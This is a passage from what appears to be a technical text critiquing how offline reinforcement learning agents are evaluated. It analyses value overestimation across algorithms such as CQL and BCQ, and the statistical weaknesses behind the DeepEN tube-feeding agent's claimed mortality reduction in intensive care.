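Chu and colleagues trained six algorithms with 48 settings each and compared the predicted values of initial states with the average logged return of −1.36. The average predictions were:

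| Algorithm | Predicted initial value |
|---|---|
| CQL | −0.39 |
| BCQ | 0.32 |
| Double DQN | 0.39 |
| DQN | 0.75 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2.24 |
| Neural fitted Q | 29.75 |

They treat the distance between the prediction and −1.36, the average return of the logged random play, as overestimation, and conclude that CQL is best at limiting it. But an agent that learned anything useful should earn more than −1.36, and an accurate critic should predict more. The difference between the prediction and the logged return is the prediction gap plus the improvement over the behaviour policy, and we can't separate the two using the log's average return.

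A small improvement in reward would explain most of these predictions. People played about 46 steps on average, and a reward of 1 at each of 46 steps has a discounted value of 37 at γ = 0.99. BCQ's prediction is 1.68 above the logged return, so its critic is right if its policy earns about 0.05 more reward per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. CQL's critic may be more accurate, or it may undervalue a policy as good as BCQ's.

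The comparison also understates the errors, because Chu and colleagues used the training step in each run where the prediction was closest to the logged return. Someone deploying the agent would more likely use the last step, where the prediction could be much further off.

With some settings, neural fitted Q, which lacks a delayed target network, predicted a value of 323.68. This is certainly an overestimate, because no reward exceeds 1 and so no value can exceed 100.

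Importance sampling couldn't resolve the rest, even though β is known exactly, because a deterministic policy would match a random 46-step session with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁴. With so few states, the count-based test described earlier is simpler. If an agent mostly picks state-action pairs with no records, its values are based on guesses, whichever algorithm produced them.

### Feeding patients in intensive care

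*DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, the records of 11,378 intensive-care patients, to train an agent that sets calories, protein and water for tube feeding every four hours. The agent receives a reward of 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards for keeping blood glucose, phosphate and sodium in range. It combines Double DQN with CQL's penalty.

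To estimate values, they trained an FQE critic for each policy and computed doubly robust estimates on held-out patients. They then converted the values into mortality. They grouped the patients by a critic's average value for the clinicians' actual decisions, recorded how many in each group died, and read each policy's expected mortality off the resulting curve:

| Policy | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
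|---|---|---|
| DeepEN | 9.48 | 18.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 8.17 | 22.6% |
| Clinicians | 8.11 | 22.8% |
| Feeding guidelines | 7.52 | 25.2% |
| Random | 5.73 | 28.7% |

This procedure passed one check. It estimated 22.8% mortality for clinicians, close to the actual 22.5%, and the clone's figures nearly match the clinicians'. But the log covers both policies' actions well, so the check provides little evidence about DeepEN's value where DeepEN departs from the clinicians.

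The estimated reduction in mortality depends on a difference in value of 1.37, and it would disappear if FQE overestimated DeepEN's value by that much. Converting value to mortality also assumes that a policy that raises the estimated value would lower mortality by the corresponding amount. It might not, since patients with high values may have died less often because they were healthier to begin with.

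The doubly robust correction probably can't remove a large error in FQE. If DeepEN is deterministic and clinicians choose its preferred action 20% of the time, about 18 of the roughly 2,276 test patients would match its first three decisions, and probably none or one would match the first five. The records contain about 20 decisions per patient, so the value estimate would depend almost entirely on FQE for the later ones. Tan and colleagues don't report an effective sample size, which would show how serious the problem is. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between patients but not extrapolation error.

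To limit out-of-support actions, DeepEN allows only the 51 dose combinations that appear in the data, out of 64 possible ones. This rules out combinations nobody used, but a dose that is common for one patient may be unheard of for another, and the rarest allowed combination makes up less than 0.1% of decisions. DeepEN also uses CQL, whose penalty discourages rare actions but doesn't forbid them. Neither step shows how likely clinicians were to choose DeepEN's doses for the same patient, which a likelihood test could estimate from the same records.

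Third, they measured how far clinicians' doses were from DeepEN's. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, and the association remained after they adjusted for age, sex, weight and organ failure. Distance from a random policy was not associated with mortality. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepEN has learned something relevant to outcomes, but acknowledge that it doesn't establish causation.

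Their own regression is a reason for caution, because the association is reversed for the behaviour clone. Patients whose treatment differed more from the clone's recommendations died less often. If this association were causal, typical clinical practice would be harmful, yet the clone's estimated mortality is the same as the clinicians'. The adjustment evidently does not account for some differences between patients.

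The result is also sensitive to the reward. With no reward for blood measurements, estimated mortality was 22.1%, barely below the clinicians'. It fell to 18.8% at the chosen weight for that reward and rose to 22.0% at the highest weight. The 18.8% figure is identical to the main result on test patients, so the researchers may have compared the weights on those same patients, which would make the chosen weight look better than it is.

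Tan and colleagues propose a silent trial as a next step, in which the agent makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. The trial would show how often the agent's recommended doses differ from current practice and whether new patients resemble those in the log. It wouldn't show what happens to a patient who receives a dose that no clinician would have given.
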